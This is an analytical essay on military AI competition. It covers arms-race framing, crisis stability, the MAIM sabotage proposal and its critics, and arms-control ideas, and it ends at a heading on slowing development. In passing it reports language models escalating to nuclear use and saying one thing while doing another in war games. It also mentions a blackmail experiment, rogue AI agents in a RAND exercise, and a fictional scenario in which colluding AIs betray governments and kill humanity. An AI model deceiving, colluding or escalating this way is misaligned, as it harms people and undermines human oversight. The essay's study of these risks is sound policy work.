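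Rendall and colleagues warn of three risks, not all of which depend on one side gaining a decisive advantage. The first is that the United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win. The second is war. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could overestimate its strength and think it would win. A race could also lead countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to correct a mistake. The third is that people lose control of AI altogether, which, unlike the other two, would threaten the winner as much as the loser. Racing would make this more likely by taking time and money away from safety research and by making it harder for the United States and China to work together on it.

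Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, as it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But they think China might start to race if it came to believe the United States was racing.

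### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that military competition over AI was not an arms race. He used a definition by Michael Wallace, who studied arms races in the 1970s. Wallace thought that military spending normally grew by 4% or 5% a year, after inflation, and that in an arms race it grew by more than 10% in two or more rival countries at once. An estimate for 2020 put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, or about 0.7% of its budget, which Scharre concluded was far too little to count as an arms race.

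In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he said AI made up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition". In his view, the side that works out how to use a new technology often gains more than the side that gets it first or has the best version, as when armies had to learn what to do with tanks. A ministry with the larger AI could therefore lose to a developer that had spent years learning how hospitals' computers work.

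The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in 2027, almost six times the 2020 estimate for all AI research and development. That is an increase of about 29% a year before inflation, but the comparison is rough because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing and a request is not the same as spending. Wallace's test is about total military spending, so AI spending could grow this fast without meeting it.

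CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects to the term for other reasons. It argues that the leading AI companies are trying to make a profit, not build weapons, and that progress can be measured in so many ways that almost anyone can pick figures to support their story. The point about companies is weaker now that eight of them have agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Arbel and Tokson add that a race needs a finish line, and that AI has none unless the winner uses its lead to conquer or permanently disable the loser. They also worry that talk of a race could start one, because each country would see the other's investment as a sign of hostility.

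The dispute over the name matters less for Richardson's model, because two sides can react strongly to each other while spending only 1% of their budgets on AI. Scharre himself thinks the competition is dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma and worries most about an "arms race in speed". If one side lets its machines fire without waiting for a person, the other may have to do the same or lose, even if neither trusts its machines to make good decisions.

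He compares this to the stock market, where programs trade within milliseconds and have sometimes made prices collapse before anyone could react. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Two countries at war have nothing comparable to halt the fighting, so they would have to agree on a way to stop it themselves.

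## Whether a standoff between armed AIs would hold

Two armed rivals may avoid a war even if they have no way to stop one. Their standoff has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Suppose that continued peace is worth 10 to each rival, striking first is worth 6, and being struck first is worth 2. Each side then does better by waiting unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 50%. If AI weapons raise the value of striking first to 9 and cut the value of being struck first to 0, both rivals still prefer peace, but each does better by attacking if it thinks that chance is above 10%.

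Turchin and Denkenberger call a cold war between AIs "semi-stable". If many powerful AIs appeared at about the same time, they think force or alliances might reduce them to two blocs, much as British and American politics tends to settle into two main parties. Each bloc would hesitate to attack because the other could destroy it in return. But they describe this stability as "more like an attractor than a guarantee". An attractor is a state that a system tends to return to, though a large enough disturbance can push the system out of it. The Cold War had several close calls, and each side kept hoping that it would eventually win. It ended without a nuclear war, but we can't tell from a single case how much of that was due to luck rather than stability.

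### When machines react to machines

Nuclear missiles made it possible to fight a world war in about half an hour, and Turchin and Denkenberger think a war between two military AIs could be even shorter. Two AIs might compete stably for years, then lose that stability within minutes or even milliseconds and attack each other with increasingly powerful cyberweapons. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which high-speed trading programs helped cause. American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour.

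Suppose each AI answers every intrusion with one 10% stronger, to discourage the next. After 50 replies, the intrusions are about 117 times as strong as the first. Officials have seven weeks to notice and call a halt if each reply takes a day, but less than a minute if each takes a second.

During the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading one important contract. Scharre noted that countries at war have no similar mechanism. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards, but no one can undo the harm from a power cut at a hospital.

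An AI can escalate this quickly only with weapons it controls directly. Missiles take minutes to arrive and armies take days to move, so a sudden war is most plausible inside computer networks, unless someone has also connected the AI to missiles. Slower decisions carry risks too. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes strategists' worry that defence planners will rely on AI recommendations that they can't inspect and that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an AI strategist that advises its government to strike now or lose forever. Such advice could come from a fault in the AI, but it could also be correct.

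### Why a side that is falling behind might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational rivals should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later.

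Suppose two sides dispute a prize that yields 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole prize is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. One side is growing weaker, and its probability of winning a war would fall from 0.5 now to 0.1 next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the weakening side. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire yield of 1 this year. Next year, fighting will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so its rival won't need to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, so the weakening side attacks.

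A better deal is possible in theory. The weakening side could take everything this year and a third of the yield every year after that, which would also be worth 4. The rising side would get 6, compared with 4 from a war now. But next year the rising side could get 8 by fighting and only about 6.7 by keeping its promise to hand over a third. The weakening side can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise.

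The same arithmetic shows what would remove the reason to attack. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Change | Peace can be as good as war for the weakening side if |
|---|---|
| It loses strength more slowly | its chance of winning next year is at least 43% |
| War costs more | the cost to each side is at least 4 |
| An attack is less likely to work now | its chance of winning now is at most 20% |
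| It trusts its rival to split the prize equally from next year | it is at least 67% sure of this |

Fast progress in AI is dangerous in this example because it makes the rival's strength drop further. A rival whose chance of winning falls from 50% to 45% in a year can still accept a deal. Turchin and Denkenberger expect countries that are behind in AI, especially Russia and to a lesser extent China, to feel this pressure. They compare these countries to a chess player who is losing the advantage and must attack, and they name data centres, chip factories and even scientists as possible targets.

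Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a role-playing exercise in which teams represent governments and others in the AI race. Players whose governments were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a very powerful AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. In a more encouraging real case, the United States knew after 1945 that it would eventually lose its monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Leaders may find it harder to start a war than strategic calculations would imply, or doubt that a victory would settle anything.

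A purely defensive AI can also create a commitment problem. If the developer in the opening example announces that a much better guard for the hospitals will be ready in six months, the defence ministry may decide to break in now. The new guard threatens nobody, but it would end the ministry's chance to win by breaking in. The developer could avoid this by installing the guard before announcing it. It could also reassure the ministry about everything except the hospitals, though that might not be enough if the ministry wants the hospitals to fail.

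Sharing technology is another way to keep the balance from shifting. Turchin and Denkenberger mention the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, hoping to create a balanced world sooner. To do the same, a developer with good aims would have to give its best AI to the ministry, which could then use it for the attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal to turn the motive to attack a leader into a reason for nobody to seek a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate it, the argument has four steps:

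1. A country that alone had a superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise to use the AI peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could sabotage it. The data centres are huge and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and most AI companies have weak security.
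4. A country that expects sabotage has less to gain from a bid for dominance, so it holds back.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect one in return. Under MAIM, rivals instead act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran within six months of the essay's publication.

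The threat is meant to escalate from covert interference with an AI's training to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities, giving the builder a chance to back down at each step. Under the proposal, countries would also discuss their limits in advance, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities. They would avoid fortifying the data centres so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

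MAIM would also apply to a benevolent AI. If a civilian developer were close to building a superintelligence meant to serve everyone, other countries could not confirm its purpose and would have the same reason to sabotage it. Turchin and Denkenberger predicted in 2018 that even a private project might provoke a cyberattack or nuclear strike if a rival country expected it to succeed. They thought the project's leaders might therefore work in secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell a benevolent project from a hostile one.

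### Seeing a bid in time

Countries can deter a bid for dominance only if they can detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they probably can't do so reliably. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leaves little physical evidence. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials and many American AI developers said it had surprised them. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or take place across a dozen laboratories at once. An agent who enters a laboratory to check its progress can also steal its methods, so the laboratory's government may treat the spying as part of the race.

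If a country fails to notice a rival's bid for dominance, it may end up under that rival's control. But it may also start an unnecessary war if it mistakes a national cloud-computing project for civilian use for such a bid.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and a country's spies detect 90% of real bids but wrongly raise the alarm over 5% of harmless projects. A government that attacked after every alarm would then hit a harmless project about 73% of the time.

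AI Frontiers also describes how fear of a false alarm could cause an attack. Each side thinks the other will attack if it believes its rival is close to superintelligence, so each decides to attack first. Crisis stability fails in the same way in the example at the start of the section, where a small chance of being struck is enough to prompt a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say the race to superintelligence creates this risk with or without MAIM. They expect inspections and regular talks to reduce it. Their reply is fair if countries would threaten sabotage anyway, but less convincing if publicly endorsing sabotage makes governments more willing to attempt it. Hendrycks and Khoja do want norms to become more accepting of such attacks.

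### Drawing a line

A threat also needs a red line, a limit that triggers the response when crossed. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They call this an intelligence recursion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, thinks this line comes too late. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AIs take over research gradually, so a builder can approach the line without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. A model trained to write ordinary software also tends to get better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Developers can also improve a model considerably after an inspector has tested it.

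According to MIRI, the plan to use threats to get inspections is circular. A country needs inspections to detect a rival's violations, but it can demand them only by threatening to punish violations it cannot yet detect. To avoid this, it would have to threaten something else its rival values, which is closer to blackmail than to sabotaging a dangerous project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the grid may have survived for other reasons, such as that no country wanted a war with the United States. A power grid failure is also obvious, while it would be hard to tell whether a laboratory's research programme had crossed a line, even if both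 governments agreed exactly where the line was.

Experts also disagree about how much time rivals would have to act after a country crosses the line. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks. They write that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. If Abecassis is right, countries would have to choose an earlier line. MIRI proposes one based on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could monitor that more easily, but the earlier line would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

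### Whether sabotage is enough of a threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its AI project, because it loses the project whether it stops or its rivals destroy it.

Suppose a country's project costs 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, but sabotage works nine times out of ten. Carrying on is then worth 5 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make stopping the better choice, unless the country also risked losing something else.

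MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training and can go back to the last good one. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known cyberattack on physical equipment, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In role-playing exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Rivals might have to threaten a determined builder's cities or economy to deter it, and MIRI considers such threats more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

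Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A builder that expects attacks has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals sabotage only the riskiest ones. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends and could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The phrase is vague, but most of the remaining steps on the escalation ladder are acts of war. MAIM might therefore delay a cautious government's project but lead to war sooner if the government is reckless.

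If both sides sabotage each other equally, they may both just develop AI more slowly. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the model less stable. Sabotage in this model results from a failure to cooperate, while in MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to bring about cooperation.

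Other strategists recommend making attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. In the commitment example, the target's resilience lowers the chance that an attack by the weakening side would succeed, and that side has no reason to attack if the chance is 20% or less.

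Making systems resilient is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Both approaches have drawbacks. A bunker around a data centre protects it from attack by a nervous neighbour, but it would also protect a real bid for dominance, and the neighbour cannot tell whether the project inside is harmless. Resilience is clearly better for an AI that only guards hospitals, because nobody outside the war has much to fear from its survival.

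### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

MAIM assumes that a superintelligence might let its owner escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon argued that this is unlikely. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

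A country could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or by stopping every weapon that its rival launched. To destroy them all, the country would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. If the rival had 200 weapons and each attack on one had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13%. The rival could lower that chance further by adding decoys.

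Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The other side can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes. It can protect its command systems from hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. An AI has to obey the laws of physics, and it cannot predict where a submarine will go if a coin toss decides the route.

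Nuclear weapons also make strength less of an advantage. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half as many people as South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even for a country with a brilliant AI.

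If Fearon is right, the first step of MAIM is much weaker and a country that is falling behind in AI has less reason to panic. Nuclear weapons also raise the cost of war, which removes the motive to attack in the commitment example once the cost reaches 4. But this protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them, and the city in the opening example may not be in one. Even if it is, a ministry may be able to disable power stations without risking a nuclear response.

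Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that stability also depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Some of the countermeasures Fearon lists would also frighten people. A bomb hidden in a rival's port would preserve deterrence, but the rival would struggle to see it as defensive, and an accident could kill many people.

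Fearon suggests that hacking might discourage war. A general who suspects that the enemy is inside the army's computers can't be sure that a complicated attack will work, so both sides may be less willing to start one. He calls this a mild force for peace, and says it applies only if both sides have roughly equal abilities. He also admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could control people's minds, though he considers such an AI fanciful. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and small groups make biological weapons, which deterrence between states would do little to prevent.

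### Whether faster progress could steady relations

In another essay from the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's strength and limits and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period of uncertainty allows more chances for misjudgement, so she thinks fast development could be safer than slow development, provided governments can follow one another's progress.

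She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. An AI could simulate a blockade, for example, and warn a president that the other side would see it as the start of an invasion. If rival governments ran separate simulations with similar methods, their forecasts might agree often enough to make misunderstandings less likely.

The essay is right that ignorance causes wars, but ignorance isn't the only cause. In the commitment example, both sides know exactly how strong each is this year and will be next year, and the weakening side still attacks. An accurate simulation wouldn't prevent this, because it would show that the weakening side is better off attacking. Faster progress would give that side more reason to attack, since its strength would drop more each year.

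Kreps' condition of openness is also hard to meet in a race. She acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may lose out, and she suggests small steps, such as publishing test results or letting others monitor energy use. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that companies once held back finished models for many months, while outside testing now often lasts days or weeks. Both could be partly right, because a short period of uncertainty contains fewer crises but gives governments and engineers less time to handle each one.

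### Crises played by language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behaved as national leaders in simulated worlds of eight countries each. The models chose from a fixed list of actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly a record of how early ones behaved.

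Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a larger test of strategic reasoning in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range or smaller yield than those meant for cities. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes announced one intention and acted on another. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

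Payne also found that threatened sides escalated more often than they complied, and that conflict sped up when both sides' threats were credible. If real governments or military AIs behaved like this, the rising threats in MAIM would be more likely to cause a war than to prevent one.

Several things make the 95% unreliable as a forecast. The players were language models continuing a story about a crisis, and they had been trained on many thrillers in which crises end badly. Destroying a city in the game had no real consequences for them or anyone else. The designer also chose the available moves and how each crisis began, and a game that starts on the edge of war will produce more wars than ordinary diplomacy does. Models may also act differently when they think a situation is real, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment.

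The results are more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to take military advice from a model. The models did not show the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons that most people have had since 1945, and a staff officer who consulted one might wrongly expect it.

### Who is attacking?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested how people would react to an AI crisis. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 participants played the president's top security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held very senior posts, and the rest were analysts.

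The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were still spreading and had begun to take over factories, for no known reason.

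The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to act quickly to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted urgent help from China to lock down networks before the AI could spread. They couldn't mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the best response to the real attacker.

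The participants leaned towards more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines quickly, and they had no idea how to negotiate with an AI whose motives they did not know.

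Four short sessions can't show how often a real government would guess wrong. RAND designed the exercise to find gaps in American preparations, changed it slightly between runs, and had no Chinese team that could react. RAND also gave the participants the answer after a week, while real investigators might need months or never be sure.

The exercise does reveal a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can tell who did it, because the builder still loses its work. But the builder has to decide how to respond, and it may blame the wrong country or mistake sabotage for an AI that has escaped control. In a tense week, covert sabotage could be one of the easiest steps on the escalation ladder to misread, even though it is supposed to be the safest because it avoids an open clash.

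The two governments would at least need a way to ask each other what was happening. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A phone call might be enough to stop a mobilisation that takes days, but it would be far too slow for two AIs that exchange attacks every second.

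## Agreements and designs meant to prevent the contest

A hotline may be too slow to stop two AIs once they start fighting, so several people have proposed ways to keep the fight from starting. These range from a single AI that polices all the others to limits on how fast anyone may build a new AI. A ministry with a larger AI could get around most of these measures, though some would be harder to get around than others.

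### One AI to watch the rest

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", made the most sweeping suggestion in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny...* (2012). The AI Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its tasks would include ending disease and shortages of basic goods, and preventing anyone from developing technology that could stop its work, such as a hostile AI.

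Goertzel also wanted the Nanny to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He thought the idea deserved serious study but was not sure it was a good one.

If an international body ran the Nanny, governments might join because it would protect each of them from the others' AIs. The hard part is getting them to agree before the Nanny exists. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A country with the leading AI would probably also want to be the last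 to give it up.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a benevolent AI would have to be able to reach everyone alive to protect them from other AIs. They add that if it disarmed a nuclear power, that country would regard this as an act of war, even if it looked peaceful from outside. A country that had not joined would therefore have the same motive to sabotage the benevolent AI as it has to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

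A ministry that failed to stop the Nanny could try to build a stronger AI in secret, and Goertzel's limits on the Nanny's growth would help. Suppose the Nanny has an ability of 100 and may grow by only 5% a year, while a hidden military AI starts at 10 and doubles every year. The hidden AI would overtake the Nanny in about three and a half years. The Nanny therefore needs extensive surveillance to find every such project while it is still small.

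Taking over the body that runs the Nanny might be easier. Whoever managed that would have the surveillance, the robots and an AI whose job is to suppress competitors.

### Many AIs in balance

OpenAI began with nearly the opposite idea. When it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, its founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Elon Musk, then its co-chair, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against AI misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Sam Altman, the other co-chair, expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people are good and can restrain the rest.

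A balance needs no treaty, and nobody has to trust a single operator, but it works only if the weaker AIs act together. Suppose a ministry controls 20% of the world's AI computing power and 80 other owners have 1% each. Together the others have four times as much as the ministry, but if each waits for someone else to help the hospitals, the ministry outmatches each of them by 20 to one. Giving everybody the same software doesn't change this, because the ministry gets it too.

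Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander raised another objection in *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if powerful AI is hard to control, publishing the method lets the most careless team build it as soon as the most careful team can.

OpenAI soon began to share less of its work. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building powerful AI. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the weights, and revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. In an interview with The Verge that year, Sutskever said of the earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and two years later it replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

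Something like the original plan has happened anyway, because other companies release open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. But few organizations have the chips to run many copies, so a clinic could download the same model as a ministry and run one copy while the ministry runs ten thousand.

### Deals between the AIs

Two AIs might avoid a fight by proving to each other that they will keep the peace. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither side can rely on the other's bare promise to hold back. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that both sides can have reason to hold back if each must act through a program that can read the other's code. For example, each side can use a program that holds back only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Both sides then hold back, and neither gains by switching to another program. Tennenholtz called this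 a program equilibrium.

Exact copies are a fragile basis for peace, since one extra space in the code would end it. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, replaced copying with mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, with each waiting for the other, but they are not. Let C be the claim that both cooperate:

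1. If a proof of C exists, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so C is true.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough for the programs' own system of logic to prove.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C.
4. So a proof of C exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

As long as its logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can also cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. LaVictoire and colleagues describe another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with FairBot but takes advantage of any program that cooperates with everybody. An unconditionally kind AI could therefore do worse than one whose kindness depends on what it can prove.

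These programs are a few lines long and can search for proofs without a time limit. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove what it will do in a crisis. Reading the code also doesn't show that the other side is running it. A ministry could let inspectors examine a peaceful AI in one building while running a different AI elsewhere.

The amount of trust this requires depends on how much harm deception would do. Suppose p is the chance that the other side's code is genuine and will cooperate if yours does. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 10p, since a fake gives you nothing. Defecting is worth 1, because a genuine program would detect this and defect too. Cooperation is therefore better if p is above 10%. If being deceived instead gives you a payoff of −100, because the other AI then destroys you, p has to be above 92%.

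Two AIs could also merge their goals by building a successor together and handing everything over to it. This could solve the commitment problem, because the successor would not get stronger at one side's expense. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 10 and a war was worth 4 to each side. A successor that permanently gave the weakening side between 40% and 60% of the prize would leave both sides at least as well off as a war would.

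The larger AI would get better terms in a merger. If the prize were worth 10, the ministry had a 90% chance of winning it, and each side lost 1 by fighting, then war would be worth 8 to the ministry and 0 to the AI that guards the hospitals. The ministry would therefore reject any merger that gave its interests less than 80% of the weight in the successor's goals, leaving at most 20% for the hospitals' interests.

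A bargain that works perfectly for the AIs may also harm people. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs design a shared successor, which both governments welcome as the guarantor of peace. The successor serves the two AIs' goals and later kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending, the Chinese AI betrays its own government in a secret deal. The story shows why people could need to be able to check what AIs agree to, though it is not evidence that AIs would behave this way.

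### Limits on what military AI will do

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the person in charge orders them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes out of loyalty to their users. A ruler has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out illegal orders, some of whom refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI would remove that check, so designing AI to obey the law matters especially for systems that governments use.

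A defence ministry might accept such an AI more readily than Anthropic's two bans, because lawmakers rather than a company would set the limits. But those limits would have the same gaps as the law, including those on mass surveillance. In the opening example, the law of war requires the ministry to do what it can to verify its targets, but governments disagree about how much human checking this requires. The AI might conclude that it could lawfully write the target list by itself.

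The usual objection is that the opponent's AI may have no such limits. Armed forces already live with a similar disadvantage, because most of the law of war binds a country even when its enemy breaks it, and they have other ways to win. The disadvantage would be hardest to accept if breaking the law could decide the war within minutes. The ministry could also get round the design by training the refusals away or telling the AI that a hospital is a barracks, and a larger AI would help it make the lie convincing.

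#### Circuit breakers

Paul Scharre thinks military incentives make a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, and would prefer circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. He told Rodriguez that a speed limit on warfare is appealing but that he doesn't know how to impose one. People have sometimes paused on their own. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov did not pass on the alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more.

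In a war, each side would have to build its own circuit breaker to pause its AI. Suppose the two AIs in the earlier example, whose intrusions grew by 10% with each reply, had to stop after ten replies and wait for an officer. The last intrusion would be only about 2.6 times as strong as the first.

If a breaker pauses an AI after ten replies, a larger AI could provoke ten trivial replies, then make its real attack during the pause. A breaker that stops only attacks may solve this. An AI protecting hospitals could then keep blocking intruders and repairing machines during the pause, but an AI that relies on counterattacks for its defence would be vulnerable.

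In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one such limit, affirming that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, so each country has to trust the other to comply. In 2026 the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, a move Dario Amodei has praised.

#### Separating military from civilian AI

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that inspectors can recognise, but military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same machines. To check an AI system, an inspector would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets.

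One proposal would make the two kinds of AI easier to tell apart without a worldwide treaty. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for military AI, such as watermarks that outsiders can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies would join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards, help pay for compliance and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

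This could help the hospitals in the opening example, because an attacker could no longer claim to have mistaken their guard for a military system. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been working on a similar mark, a digital version of its emblem that would identify hospitals' computers as protected. But a mark deters only attackers who want to respect it, and it would help the others find targets.

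A watermark can prove that a system is military, but a system without one could still be military. The ministry could run an unmarked AI in a rented data centre among thousands of ordinary customers. The cartel would also have to reverse the Pentagon's current practice of putting commercial companies' models on its classified networks. Those companies would want a lot of money to build and maintain a separate product.

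### Slowing development

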